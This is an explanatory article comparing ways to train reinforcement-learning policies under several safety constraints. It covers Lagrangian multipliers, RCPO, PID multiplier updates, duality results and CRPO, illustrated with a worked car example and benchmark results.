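# Comparing strategies for handling multiple safety constraints in policy-gradient reinforcement learning

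## What does it mean to train a policy under several safety constraints?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to earn a high reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the agent may do while earning it. A self-driving car, for example, should reach its destination quickly, but it should also satisfy separate safety constraints, such as staying in its lane, keeping below the speed limit and not driving so slowly that it holds up traffic. These constraints can conflict. Researchers have proposed several ways to train one agent under many constraints, and most differ in how much weight they give each constraint every time training changes the agent's behaviour.

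### Policies, returns and policy gradients

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define a policy $\pi$ as a function that assigns to each state $s$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for every action $a$. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Chance affects both the policy and the environment, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return:

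$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

In current work the policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient is a list of how fast the expected return changes as each parameter increases. A small step along the gradient raises the expected return more than an equally small step in any other direction.

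The agent does not know how its environment works, so it cannot calculate this gradient exactly, but it can estimate it from experience. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods for doing this, runs the policy for some episodes, takes the gradient of the log-probability of each action the agent chose, and weights it by the return the agent earned. Updating the policy in the resulting direction makes actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Every method for handling several constraints relies on the fact that the same calculation works for any quantity that adds up over an episode. For example, replacing the reward with a count of lane crossings estimates the gradient of the expected number of crossings.

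A gradient is informative only near the current policy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) treat the standard update as a linear approximation that holds within a small distance of that policy, and note that neural-network policies can collapse after a single bad update. Much of the design of practical algorithms goes into keeping steps small enough for the approximation to hold but large enough for the policy to learn.

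Four such algorithms recur in the experiments on multiple constraints. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places them all in the actor-critic family, in which a learned estimate of future return (the critic) guides the policy (the actor):

- TRPO, trust region policy optimisation, improves the policy as far as it can while keeping the average change in its action probabilities under a fixed bound.
- PPO, proximal policy optimisation, gets a similar effect more cheaply, by removing the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set range.
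- SAC, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for randomness to the return, which keeps the agent exploring.
- DDPG, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains a policy that outputs one definite action per state and shifts that action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises.

TRPO and PPO learn from episodes that the current policy has just produced, while SAC and DDPG also reuse stored experience from earlier policies. None of the four handles safety constraints in its original form, so researchers use them as base algorithms and add a strategy for handling the costs. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares such strategies on all four algorithms, including its own method, GradS.

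### Several costs, each with its own limit

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It takes the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and adds $N$ cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and $N$ limits $d_1, \dots, d_N$. Each cost function gives a number for every step, often simply 1 when a particular unsafe event happens and 0 when it does not. The expected total cost $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ has the same definition as the expected return, with $c_i$ in place of the reward. The problem is then:

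$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. Exceeding any limit rules a policy out, even if it earns twice the reward of a feasible one. Staying further below a limit does not improve a policy's ranking. With a limit of 25, for example, a policy with an expected cost of 5 ranks no higher than one with an expected cost of 24 and the same return.

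These limits apply to averages. Ignoring discounting, a policy that crosses the lane boundary 50 times in half of its episodes and never in the other half meets a limit of 25. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui count the expected-total limit as one of seven common ways to state a safety requirement. Some of the others must hold at every time step, or with certainty. A robot arm's torque limit needs one of these stricter forms because, as Kushwaha and colleagues point out, exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind (2024) also distinguish, on their GradS project page, between the safety of a whole trajectory, which their experiments address, and the safety of each state. The CMDP's limits apply only to the policy that solves the problem, so an agent can break them many times during training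 and still end up with a feasible policy.

All of this assumes that a feasible policy exists. Yao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their convergence analysis depends on it. A designer can easily violate it by accident. For example, no policy can satisfy tight limits on both driving above 60 km/h and driving below 80 km/h. Each added constraint either shrinks the set of feasible policies or leaves it unchanged, and with a large neural network there is no simple way to test whether any feasible policy remains.

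### Why not one weighted reward?

A designer could avoid the CMDP by subtracting each cost from the reward with a hand-picked weight, then running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. However, suitable weights are hard to find, and the difficulty grows quickly with the number of costs.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured this in a simulated arena like one a video-game studio might use. The agent had to reach a goal and, depending on the experiment, also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it, and many also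 navigated well. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 agents met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 did.

Trying seven values per weight gives a coarse grid that may miss good combinations. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method would reduce the work. But even a single cost can be hard to weight. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, it incurred massive costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

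Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that nobody knows before training which weight will produce a desired level of safety. A weight sets how much reward to trade for a reduction in cost. The resulting level of cost depends on everything else in the problem, including the other weights, so the designer has to choose the weights together. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add that weights make accountability harder, because raising a limit from 25 to 40 visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a weight can have the same effect and pass for routine tuning.

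Sometimes no weight reliably leads the agent to the best policy within the limit. Suppose a car can take a fast route with reward 10 and cost 40, or a slow route with reward 4 and cost 10, and the limit is 25. The best feasible policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of exactly 25. Any weight below 0.2 favours the fast route, and any weight above 0.2 favours the slow one. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the agent has no incentive to settle on half and half. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a constrained problem whose optimal policy cannot be induced by any linear combination of rewards. They conclude that classical methods with learned multipliers can also fail on such problems. Setting separate limits therefore lets a designer state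 the right problem without guaranteeing that a given algorithm will solve it.

Limits are hard to choose, because a sensible number for an arbitrary cost function is far from obvious. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the researchers first had to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of costs to expect. They propose using only yes-or-no costs, so that a limit is a frequency, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". Critics also object that a badly designed cost function makes an agent just as unsafe as a badly designed reward. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule against striking humans should carry over from one task to the next in a way that a reward for assembling widgets would not. Ramirez and colleagues concede that weights suit soft preferences with no clear threshold. The case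 for separate limits is strong for collisions and speeding, which are not preferences of that kind.

### The common form of the update

Once the limits are in place, the algorithm still has to turn one reward gradient and $N$ cost gradients into a single change of the parameters. Many methods do so with Lagrange multipliers: non-negative weights $\lambda_i$, one per cost, which training raises while a limit is exceeded and lowers while it is met. Yao and colleagues show that a whole group of these methods shares one formula. They write it as a loss to minimise. With the sign flipped, so that the policy climbs instead of descending, the direction of the step is:

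$$\nabla J_R - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \lambda_i \, \nabla J_{C_i}$$

The reward gradient pushes the policy towards better task performance, and subtracting each cost gradient pushes it towards fewer unsafe events of one kind. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ reflects how cost $i$ has compared with its limit over many past updates. The extra weight $w_i$ applies only to the current update and determines whether constraint $i$ counts and how strongly.

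The strategies differ largely in how they set $w$. The vanilla Lagrangian method sets every $w_i$ to 1, so all the constraints count at every step. Other methods keep only one constraint, chosen either at random or because it exceeds its limit the most, and set the other weights to 0. GradS compares the directions of the cost gradients before setting $w$. The limits $d_i$ affect the step only through the multipliers and, in some methods, the choice of $w$. They don't appear in the formula itself because the gradient of a constant is zero.

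Some methods don't fit this form. The original version of CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation) has no multipliers, so Yao and colleagues had to modify it to fit their framework. Gradient integration finds its direction by solving a small optimisation problem. The formula is still a useful common reference because it isolates the one choice on which most of the methods differ.

### Redundant, conflicting and independent constraints

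How much that choice matters depends on the angles between the cost gradients. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Yao and colleagues use it to sort pairs of constraints, with thresholds that the user sets:

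- Two constraints are redundant if the cosine of their gradients is at least $\kappa$. A step that lowers one cost then tends to lower the other.
- They are conflicting if the cosine is at most $-\sigma$. A step straight down one cost raises the other.
- They are independent if the cosine lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, with $\eta$ close to 0. A step straight down one cost barely changes the other.

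Yao and colleagues say that neither redundancy nor conflict is a fault in itself, and that simply averaging the gradients should in theory still lead to the optimal policy. Their concern is that both can hinder learning in practice. Redundant gradients add up, so the agent counts nearly the same hazard twice and becomes overcautious. Conflicting gradients can hold the policy near its starting point, because every move away from it goes against the gradient of at least one cost.

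The cosine depends only on the gradients' directions, so multiplying a gradient by a positive $\lambda_i$ does not change it. It also does not show whether a cost is above or below its limit. Conflict is a weaker condition than infeasibility. For a car that drives erratically, a maximum speed of 100 km/h and a minimum of 60 km/h may well have opposed gradients, yet a steady 80 km/h satisfies both.

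### A car with two parameters

To make the angles concrete, suppose a car's policy has just two parameters. Raising the first, which acts like a throttle, makes the car faster. The second governs how late and how hard the car brakes for bends. Raising it makes the car go over the boundary more often and crawl more often, but doesn't affect the reward. Each of these two events has a cost, which is the expected number of time steps per episode on which it occurs.

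| Quantity | Gradient | Current cost | Limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1, 0) | – | – | – |
| Boundary crossing | (0.8, 0.6) | 30 | 25 | 2 |
| Too fast | (1, 0) | 40 | 25 | 2 |
| Too slow | (−0.6, 0.8) | 20 | 25 | 2 |

The current policy is not feasible. It exceeds the boundary limit by 5 and the limit on fast driving by 15, while slow driving stays 5 under its limit. All the gradients have length 1, so the cosine of any pair is just its inner product:

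- Boundary crossing and too fast: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
- Too fast and too slow: 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6
- Boundary crossing and too slow: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

For any $\kappa$ up to 0.8 and any $\sigma$ up to 0.6, the example therefore has one redundant pair, one conflicting pair and one independent pair. Easing off the throttle reduces speeding and boundary crossings, but the car drives too slowly more often.

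The reward conflicts with a cost when their gradients point the same way, because a step that raises the reward then raises the cost as well. This is the reverse of the rule for two costs, whose gradients agree when they point the same way because the agent wants to lower both. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "gradient conflict" only for the conflict between reward and cost. In the table, the gradients for reward and for driving too fast are identical, so the quickest way to earn more reward is also the quickest way to speed more. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the conflict between reward and safety from interactions between constraints, and places GradS among methods for the latter.

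The labels in the example hold only for this policy. Suppose later training brings the car's speed under control, and the remaining boundary crossings come from careless steering. Slowing down would then do little to reduce the boundary cost, and the cosine between that cost and driving too fast would drop towards 0. Labels can also differ between driving scenes. In the one Yao and colleagues use, keeping in lane conflicts with a minimum speed, whereas boundary crossing and driving too slowly are independent in the table above. The names of two constraints don't reliably show how they interact, and a method that relies on the angles has to measure them again as the policy changes.

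## How do Lagrangian methods and RCPO weigh several constraints?

In a Lagrangian method, the designer sets the constraint limits, and the algorithm learns the multipliers that weight the constraints during training. RCPO (reward-constrained policy optimisation) uses the same multipliers but applies them to the reward.

### From limits to prices

Kushwaha and colleagues attach one multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each cost in the constrained problem. The result is the Lagrangian:

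$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \left( J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i \right)$$

Each bracket is positive if the policy exceeds limit $i$ and negative if it is below it. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify each extra unit of expected cost $i$. With $\lambda_i = 2$, an extra unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings at least two extra units of reward.

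Now suppose an opponent picks the multipliers to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. Against a policy that exceeds some limit, the opponent can raise that multiplier without bound and push $\mathcal{L}$ to minus infinity. Against a feasible policy, the opponent can do no better than to set every multiplier to zero, which leaves $\mathcal{L} = J_R$. Finding the best policy against this opponent is therefore the original constrained problem. Practical algorithms reverse the order of the two choices:

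$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda)$$

The reversed problem is easier because the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning when the multipliers are fixed. The algorithm searches for a saddle point, a pair $(\pi, \lambda)$ at which changing only the policy cannot raise $\mathcal{L}$ and changing only the multipliers cannot lower it.

In practice the algorithm alternates small steps. The policy climbs the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ and the multipliers descend it. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $-(J_{C_i} - d_i)$, so the multiplier update with step size $\eta_\lambda$ is:

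$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda_i + \eta_\lambda \left( J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i \right)\right)$$

Without the floor at zero, a multiplier could become negative and reward the agent for unsafe events. The policy step is the vanilla Lagrangian form of the common update.

At a solution neither step changes anything. A constraint with room to spare must then have a multiplier of zero, since the update would otherwise keep lowering it. Only the binding constraints remain, those whose cost exactly equals the limit, and the policy step vanishes when:

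$$\nabla J_R = \sum_{i \, \text{binding}} \lambda_i \, \nabla J_{C_i}, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Any small change that raises the reward also raises at least one cost that is already at its limit. This test is local, so with a neural network it can also hold at a policy that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall.

If driving too fast were the only binding constraint on the two-parameter car, the condition would hold with a multiplier of 1, because the reward gradient (1, 0) equals that cost's gradient. If boundary crossing and driving too slowly were the binding constraints instead, the only combination of their gradients that gives (1, 0) would be 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. Multipliers cannot be negative, so that policy would not be optimal. The car could earn more reward within both limits by using more throttle and braking earlier.

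### One vanilla update of the car

The car's actual policy exceeds two limits and has a multiplier of 2 on every cost. The vanilla step is:

$$(1, 0) - 2\,(0.8, 0.6) - 2\,(1, 0) - 2\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (-1.4, -2.8)$$

The car eases off the throttle and brakes earlier, giving up reward to reduce its costs. With a multiplier step size of 0.02, the boundary multiplier rises to 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.1, the multiplier for driving too fast rises to 2 + 0.02 × 15 = 2.3, and the multiplier for driving too slowly falls to 2 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.9.

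The car is 5 under its limit on slow driving, yet the step still penalises slow driving at full weight. Without that term, the step would be (−2.6, −1.2), and to first order the speeding cost would fall by 2.6 per unit of step size instead of 1.4. The boundary cost falls by 2.8 either way, because its gradient is perpendicular to the slow-driving gradient. Penalising slow driving, the only limit the car meets, therefore removes almost half of the progress on speeding, the limit it exceeds most.

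Without the penalty term, slow driving would become more frequent and eventually use up the spare room under the limit. But the multiplier of 2 reflects earlier updates, not how much protection the car needs now. If the car stays 5 under the limit, the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update and takes 20 updates to reach zero.

Initial multipliers and learning rates therefore have a large effect. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation for OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations. With $N$ costs, there are $N$ initial multipliers to choose. The same page lists tasks with multiple costs among the method's difficulties, and Yao and colleagues expect that extending the method to such tasks will require extensive tuning.

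### RCPO and its penalised reward

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced RCPO to handle limits on quantities that an ordinary critic cannot learn. A critic learns from a recursion in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A discounted total obeys this recursion, but an average over an episode generally doesn't, and designers may well want to limit an average, such as a robot's mean torque. (RCPO is different from CRPO, which has no multipliers and which OmniSafe (2023) lists under "primal" algorithms.)

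RCPO deals with this by using two versions of the cost. The multiplier responds to the real constraint, which the algorithm measures over whole episodes. The policy and the critic train on a penalised reward:

$$\hat{r}(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda \, c(s, a)$$

Here $c$ is a penalty for a single step, such as the torque the robot applies. Tessler and colleagues call its discounted sum a guiding penalty. This sum doesn't have to equal the constrained quantity, but lowering it should lead the policy to satisfy the constraint. With several costs, the penalised reward becomes $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$.

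The critic has the highest learning rate, the policy a lower one and the multiplier the lowest. In the convergence proof, these rates are so far apart that each part has in effect converged before the next slower one moves.

The proof also assumes that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the real constraint. Together with standard technical conditions, this implies that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy. The theorem does not guarantee that this policy earns the most reward among the feasible ones. Tessler and colleagues justify the assumption with the example of a robot that applies no torque. This policy minimises the guiding penalty and meets any torque limit, so it is enough that gradient descent can reach it from any starting point. They add that if local minima of the constraint itself can be infeasible, the algorithm may settle at an unsafe policy,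 and the constraint then only discourages violations.

That argument does not apply to the car. Parking minimises speeding and boundary crossing, but it breaks the limit on slow driving at every time step. A version of the theorem for several constraints would need roughly the assumption that any policy minimising the weighted penalties meets all the limits at once, which is much less plausible when the constraints conflict.

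### What the original experiments tested

Every experiment in the RCPO paper had a single constraint. In the first, a rover crossed a grid where shorter routes passed more rocks, and Tessler and colleagues limited its probability of crashing to 1% in one setting and 50% in another. They compared RCPO with a Lagrangian method that had no critic for the constraint and relied on whole-episode samples. RCPO converged faster and varied less between runs.

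The other experiments used six simulated robots, with PPO as the base algorithm and a limit of 25% on average torque. They compared RCPO with PPO under four fixed penalty weights (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100). The table gives average torque and reward for RCPO and for whichever fixed weight earned the most reward within the limit.

| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Best fixed weight within the limit | Its torque | Its reward |
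|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | none | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1012.2 |

RCPO finished within the limit on three robots and slightly above it on the other three, which Tessler and colleagues describe as feasible or near feasible. Its advantage is clear on Swimmer and Humanoid, but on Walker2d, PPO with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO. The experiments tried no fixed weights between 0.1 and 100, so a better fixed weight may exist for several of these robots. The results support learning one multiplier instead of guessing it, but the experiments don't test how several multipliers interact.

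### The same gradient from different code

RCPO and the vanilla Lagrangian look like different methods because one changes the reward and the other combines gradients. But expectations are linear. If the reward and all the costs have the same discount factor, the penalised reward gives:

$$\nabla \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left( r_t - \sum_i \lambda_i c_{i,t} \right)\right] = \nabla J_R - \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla J_{C_i}$$

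The right-hand side is the vanilla step. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use the same identity in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to explain why any standard algorithm can maximise the Lagrangian. For the car, RCPO's expected step, including the penalty on slow driving, is also (−1.4, −2.8). Any consistent difference between the two methods must come from how they estimate and scale the step and from how fast the multipliers move. If the discounting differs, as in the torque experiments, the policy step and the multiplier step are based on slightly different quantities.

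The methods differ mainly in their critics. RCPO trains one critic on the merged reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier may change rapidly. When the car's speeding multiplier goes from 2 to 2.3, the merged value changes in every state from which the car is likely to speed, even though the policy and the road are the same. A merged critic has to relearn those values, whereas separate critics stay correct and only the weights between them change. RCPO avoids much of this problem by changing its multipliers slowly, and it needs only one critic rather than one for the reward and one for each cost.

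A merged critic also gives no separate gradient for each constraint. It estimates an action's value after penalties as a single number, which doesn't show how much of the penalty came from speeding and how much from boundary crossing. GradS and other methods that compare the constraints' gradients therefore can't work from RCPO's critic alone. RCPO does record each cost to update the multipliers, so a researcher could estimate each gradient from whole episodes, but those estimates would be noisier.

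The methods also differ in how they scale the gradient. Large multipliers make large steps, which can destabilise training, so Stooke and colleagues divide the combined gradient by $1 + \lambda$. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Algorithms* gives the same division for PPOLag, its Lagrangian version of PPO. For the car, a natural extension is to divide by one plus the sum of the multipliers, which is 7. This gives a shorter step, (−0.2, −0.4), in the same direction. The direction can change, however, if the code first rescales the reward and cost estimates separately, as OmniSafe's settings allow. A multiplier of 2 then no longer means two units of reward per unit of cost.

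### Why multipliers oscillate

The multiplier update adds up past violations, so the multiplier is at its highest when the cost finally falls to its limit, and the penalty keeps pushing the cost down long after that. The multiplier then shrinks while the cost is under the limit, so the penalty is at its weakest when the cost rises past the limit again. As a result, the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues point out that a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error, behaves the same way.

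They follow a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, who treated training as continuous motion. Let $x$ be the parameters, $f$ the loss to minimise and $g$ the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. The parameters move by $\dot{x} = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g$ and the multiplier by $\dot{\lambda} = \alpha g$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha \, g \, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

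This is the equation of a damped spring. The last term pulls the parameters towards the limit, and $A$ is the damping, which comes from the curvature of the problem. If $A$ is small, the parameters overshoot and swing back.

Stooke and colleagues add damping through the multiplier. Their PID update, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller, first computes the current excess $\Delta = J_C - d$ and then sets:

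$$I \leftarrow \max(0, I + \Delta), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0, \; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \max(0, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\right)$$

The integral term, with strength $K_I$, is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. In the spring equation it adds $\beta \nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$, where $\beta$ is its strength, which cannot reduce the damping. The derivative term, with strength $K_D$, responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit.

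In this example, the car's speeding cost has $K_I = 0.02$, $K_P = K_D = 0.1$ and an integral term already at 2. The cost is 40, as it was at the previous update, so the derivative term starts at zero.

| Speeding cost (limit 25) | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.30 | 3.80 |
| then 20 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| then 24 | 2.18 | 2.48 |

The ordinary multiplier barely changes. The PID multiplier is much higher during the violation, drops once the cost is within its limit, and rises again when the cost climbs from 20 to 24, before any new violation. With several constraints, each cost would have its own multiplier, updated in the same way.

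Stooke and colleagues tested the idea with PPO and one combined cost in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated or changed slowly and overshot in most of the environments. Raising $K_I$ reduced the oscillations but also the reward, apparently because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations over training in all four environments they examined closely, for any $K_I$ below 0.1. In one of them, the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

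*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between the PID method and TRPO with an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, both earned an average reward of 2.91. The PID method had the lower mean cost, 13.72 against 16.65, but its worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83, against about 64 for the ordinary multiplier. A much larger study of multiplier updates, discussed later, gives stronger evidence. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the control analogy further and chooses each multiplier by solving a small control problem that predicts how the policy will respond.

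A multiplier rule cannot correct a wrong cost estimate. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes primal-dual training as highly susceptible to errors in this estimate. If the algorithm underestimates a cost that is above its limit, it may lower the multiplier when it should raise it.

### Zero duality gap and the last policy

Reversing the order of the two choices could in principle change the optimal value, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is positive, even optimal multipliers give the wrong value for the constrained problem.

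Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning with any number of constraints, assuming bounded rewards and costs and at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin. The key step in the proof is that for any two policies, some third policy visits each state and takes each action there with a frequency exactly halfway between theirs, so its reward and all its costs are also halfway between theirs. The constrained problem is therefore linear in these frequencies, although it is not linear in the policy itself.

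The theorem covers all possible policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can come within $\epsilon$ of any policy, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss in value is at most:

$$\left( B_0 + B \sum_i \lambda_i \right) \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

$B_0$ and $B$ bound the size of the reward and the costs, and the multipliers are the optimal ones for slightly tighter limits. The bound grows with the sum of the multipliers, so it is looser when meeting many of the constraints means giving up a lot of reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last factor is $100\epsilon$. According to the paper, most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so the condition may not hold. The basic theorem also has limits, since *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning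 without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the duality gap can be positive when the policy must perform well under uncertainty about the environment.

A zero duality gap means that the optimal values match, but training can still return a policy that breaks the limit. In the earlier car example, the fast route has reward 10 and cost 40, the slow route has reward 4 and cost 10, and the cost limit is 25. At the optimal multiplier of 0.2, the Lagrangian is 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 for the fast route and 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 for the slow route. The best feasible return is also 7, so the gap is zero, yet the fast route exceeds the limit by 15. An algorithm that always picks the better route for the current multiplier takes the fast route while the multiplier is below 0.2, which raises the multiplier, and the slow route while it is above 0.2, which lowers it. The average cost over many updates approaches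 25, but if training stops during a fast phase, the final policy is unsafe.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same problem with two constraints. An agent moves among three locations and earns reward at the first, but must spend at least a third of its time at each of the other two. Choosing randomly between the available moves solves the task. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to spend half the time at the first location, which leaves too little for the others. If either is above 1, the best response is to stay permanently at the location with the higher multiplier. At the optimal multipliers, both equal to 1, every policy scores the same, so knowing them doesn't help find a policy that solves the task.

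An agent trained on this task with gradient steps kept switching between behaviours that each broke a requirement, although the average over training met both. The policy also lagged behind the multipliers. One multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of experience, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. In the meantime, the multiplier kept growing and the violation got worse.

One remedy is to deploy the average of all the policies from training, but this usually requires storing all of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead feed the multipliers to the policy as an extra input and keep updating them after training, so the deployed agent switches behaviour whenever it falls behind on a requirement. They tested this on a task where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 test runs met all four requirements when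 averaged over 200,000 time steps, but the method allows violations along the way.

In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) argue that Lagrangian training also gives no safety guarantee for any policy it produces before convergence, because the multiplier at that moment may favour an unsafe one. A designer who wants to deploy the final policy therefore has to measure its costs separately, regardless of any theoretical results about the multipliers.

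### RCPO and Lagrangian PPO and TRPO in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports reward and cost for these methods on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. Each task has one cost with a limit of 25, so the results don't show how the methods weigh several constraints. Six tasks limit the robot's speed, and the other eight require it to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. TRPOLag and PPOLag are TRPO and PPO with an ordinary multiplier, and TRPOPID and CPPOPID are their PID versions. The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost met the limit after 10 million training steps. The last column uses a looser limit of 27.

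| Method | Speed tasks met (of 6) | Navigation tasks met (of 8) | All tasks met (of 14) | All tasks at 27 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 6 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| TRPOLag | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| PPOLag | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| TRPOPID | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| CPPOPID | 6 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

None of RCPO and the two ordinary Lagrangian methods, PPOLag and TRPOLag, is clearly the safest. TRPOLag meets the cost limit least often of the three if the limit is 25 and most often if it is 27, because three of its average costs are between 25.1 and 26.8. Costs vary between runs by far more than these margins. For example, PPOLag's cost on one button task is 47.86 with a standard deviation of 103.27.

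The differences in reward are larger. TRPOLag earned the most of the three on seven tasks, PPOLag on five and RCPO on two. But a higher reward matters little if the policy breaks the cost limit, and on one button task all three broke it while earning rewards between −2.04 and 0.33. Unconstrained algorithms earned about 18 to 22 on that task, with costs above 330. OmniSafe lists RCPO and TRPO as second-order methods, whereas PPO is a first-order method. Comparing RCPO with PPOLag therefore mixes the effect of the constraint handling with that of the base algorithm.

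The PID update helped TRPO more than PPO. TRPOPID met three more limits than TRPOLag, but it earned less reward on 11 of the 14 tasks.

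## What happens when each update handles only one constraint?

Xu, Liang and Lan introduced constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) in *CRPO* (2021). Instead of using multipliers, CRPO checks the current costs at each update and then either reduces one violated cost or improves the reward.

### One check, then one step

A CRPO update works as follows:

1. Estimate the value of each action, separately for the reward and for every cost.
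2. Combine these values into an estimate of each expected total cost. This needs no further experience from the environment.
3. If every estimate is at most $d_i + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance, add the current policy to a list and take one step to raise the reward.
4. Otherwise, pick any one cost that exceeds its limit by more than $\tau$ and take one step to lower it.

When training ends, CRPO returns a policy chosen at random from the list. Every policy on the list passed the check, but the last policy trained may not have.

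The steps are ordinary reinforcement-learning updates, so TRPO, PPO, SAC and DDPG can all perform them. In step 4, the cost replaces the reward and the sign changes.

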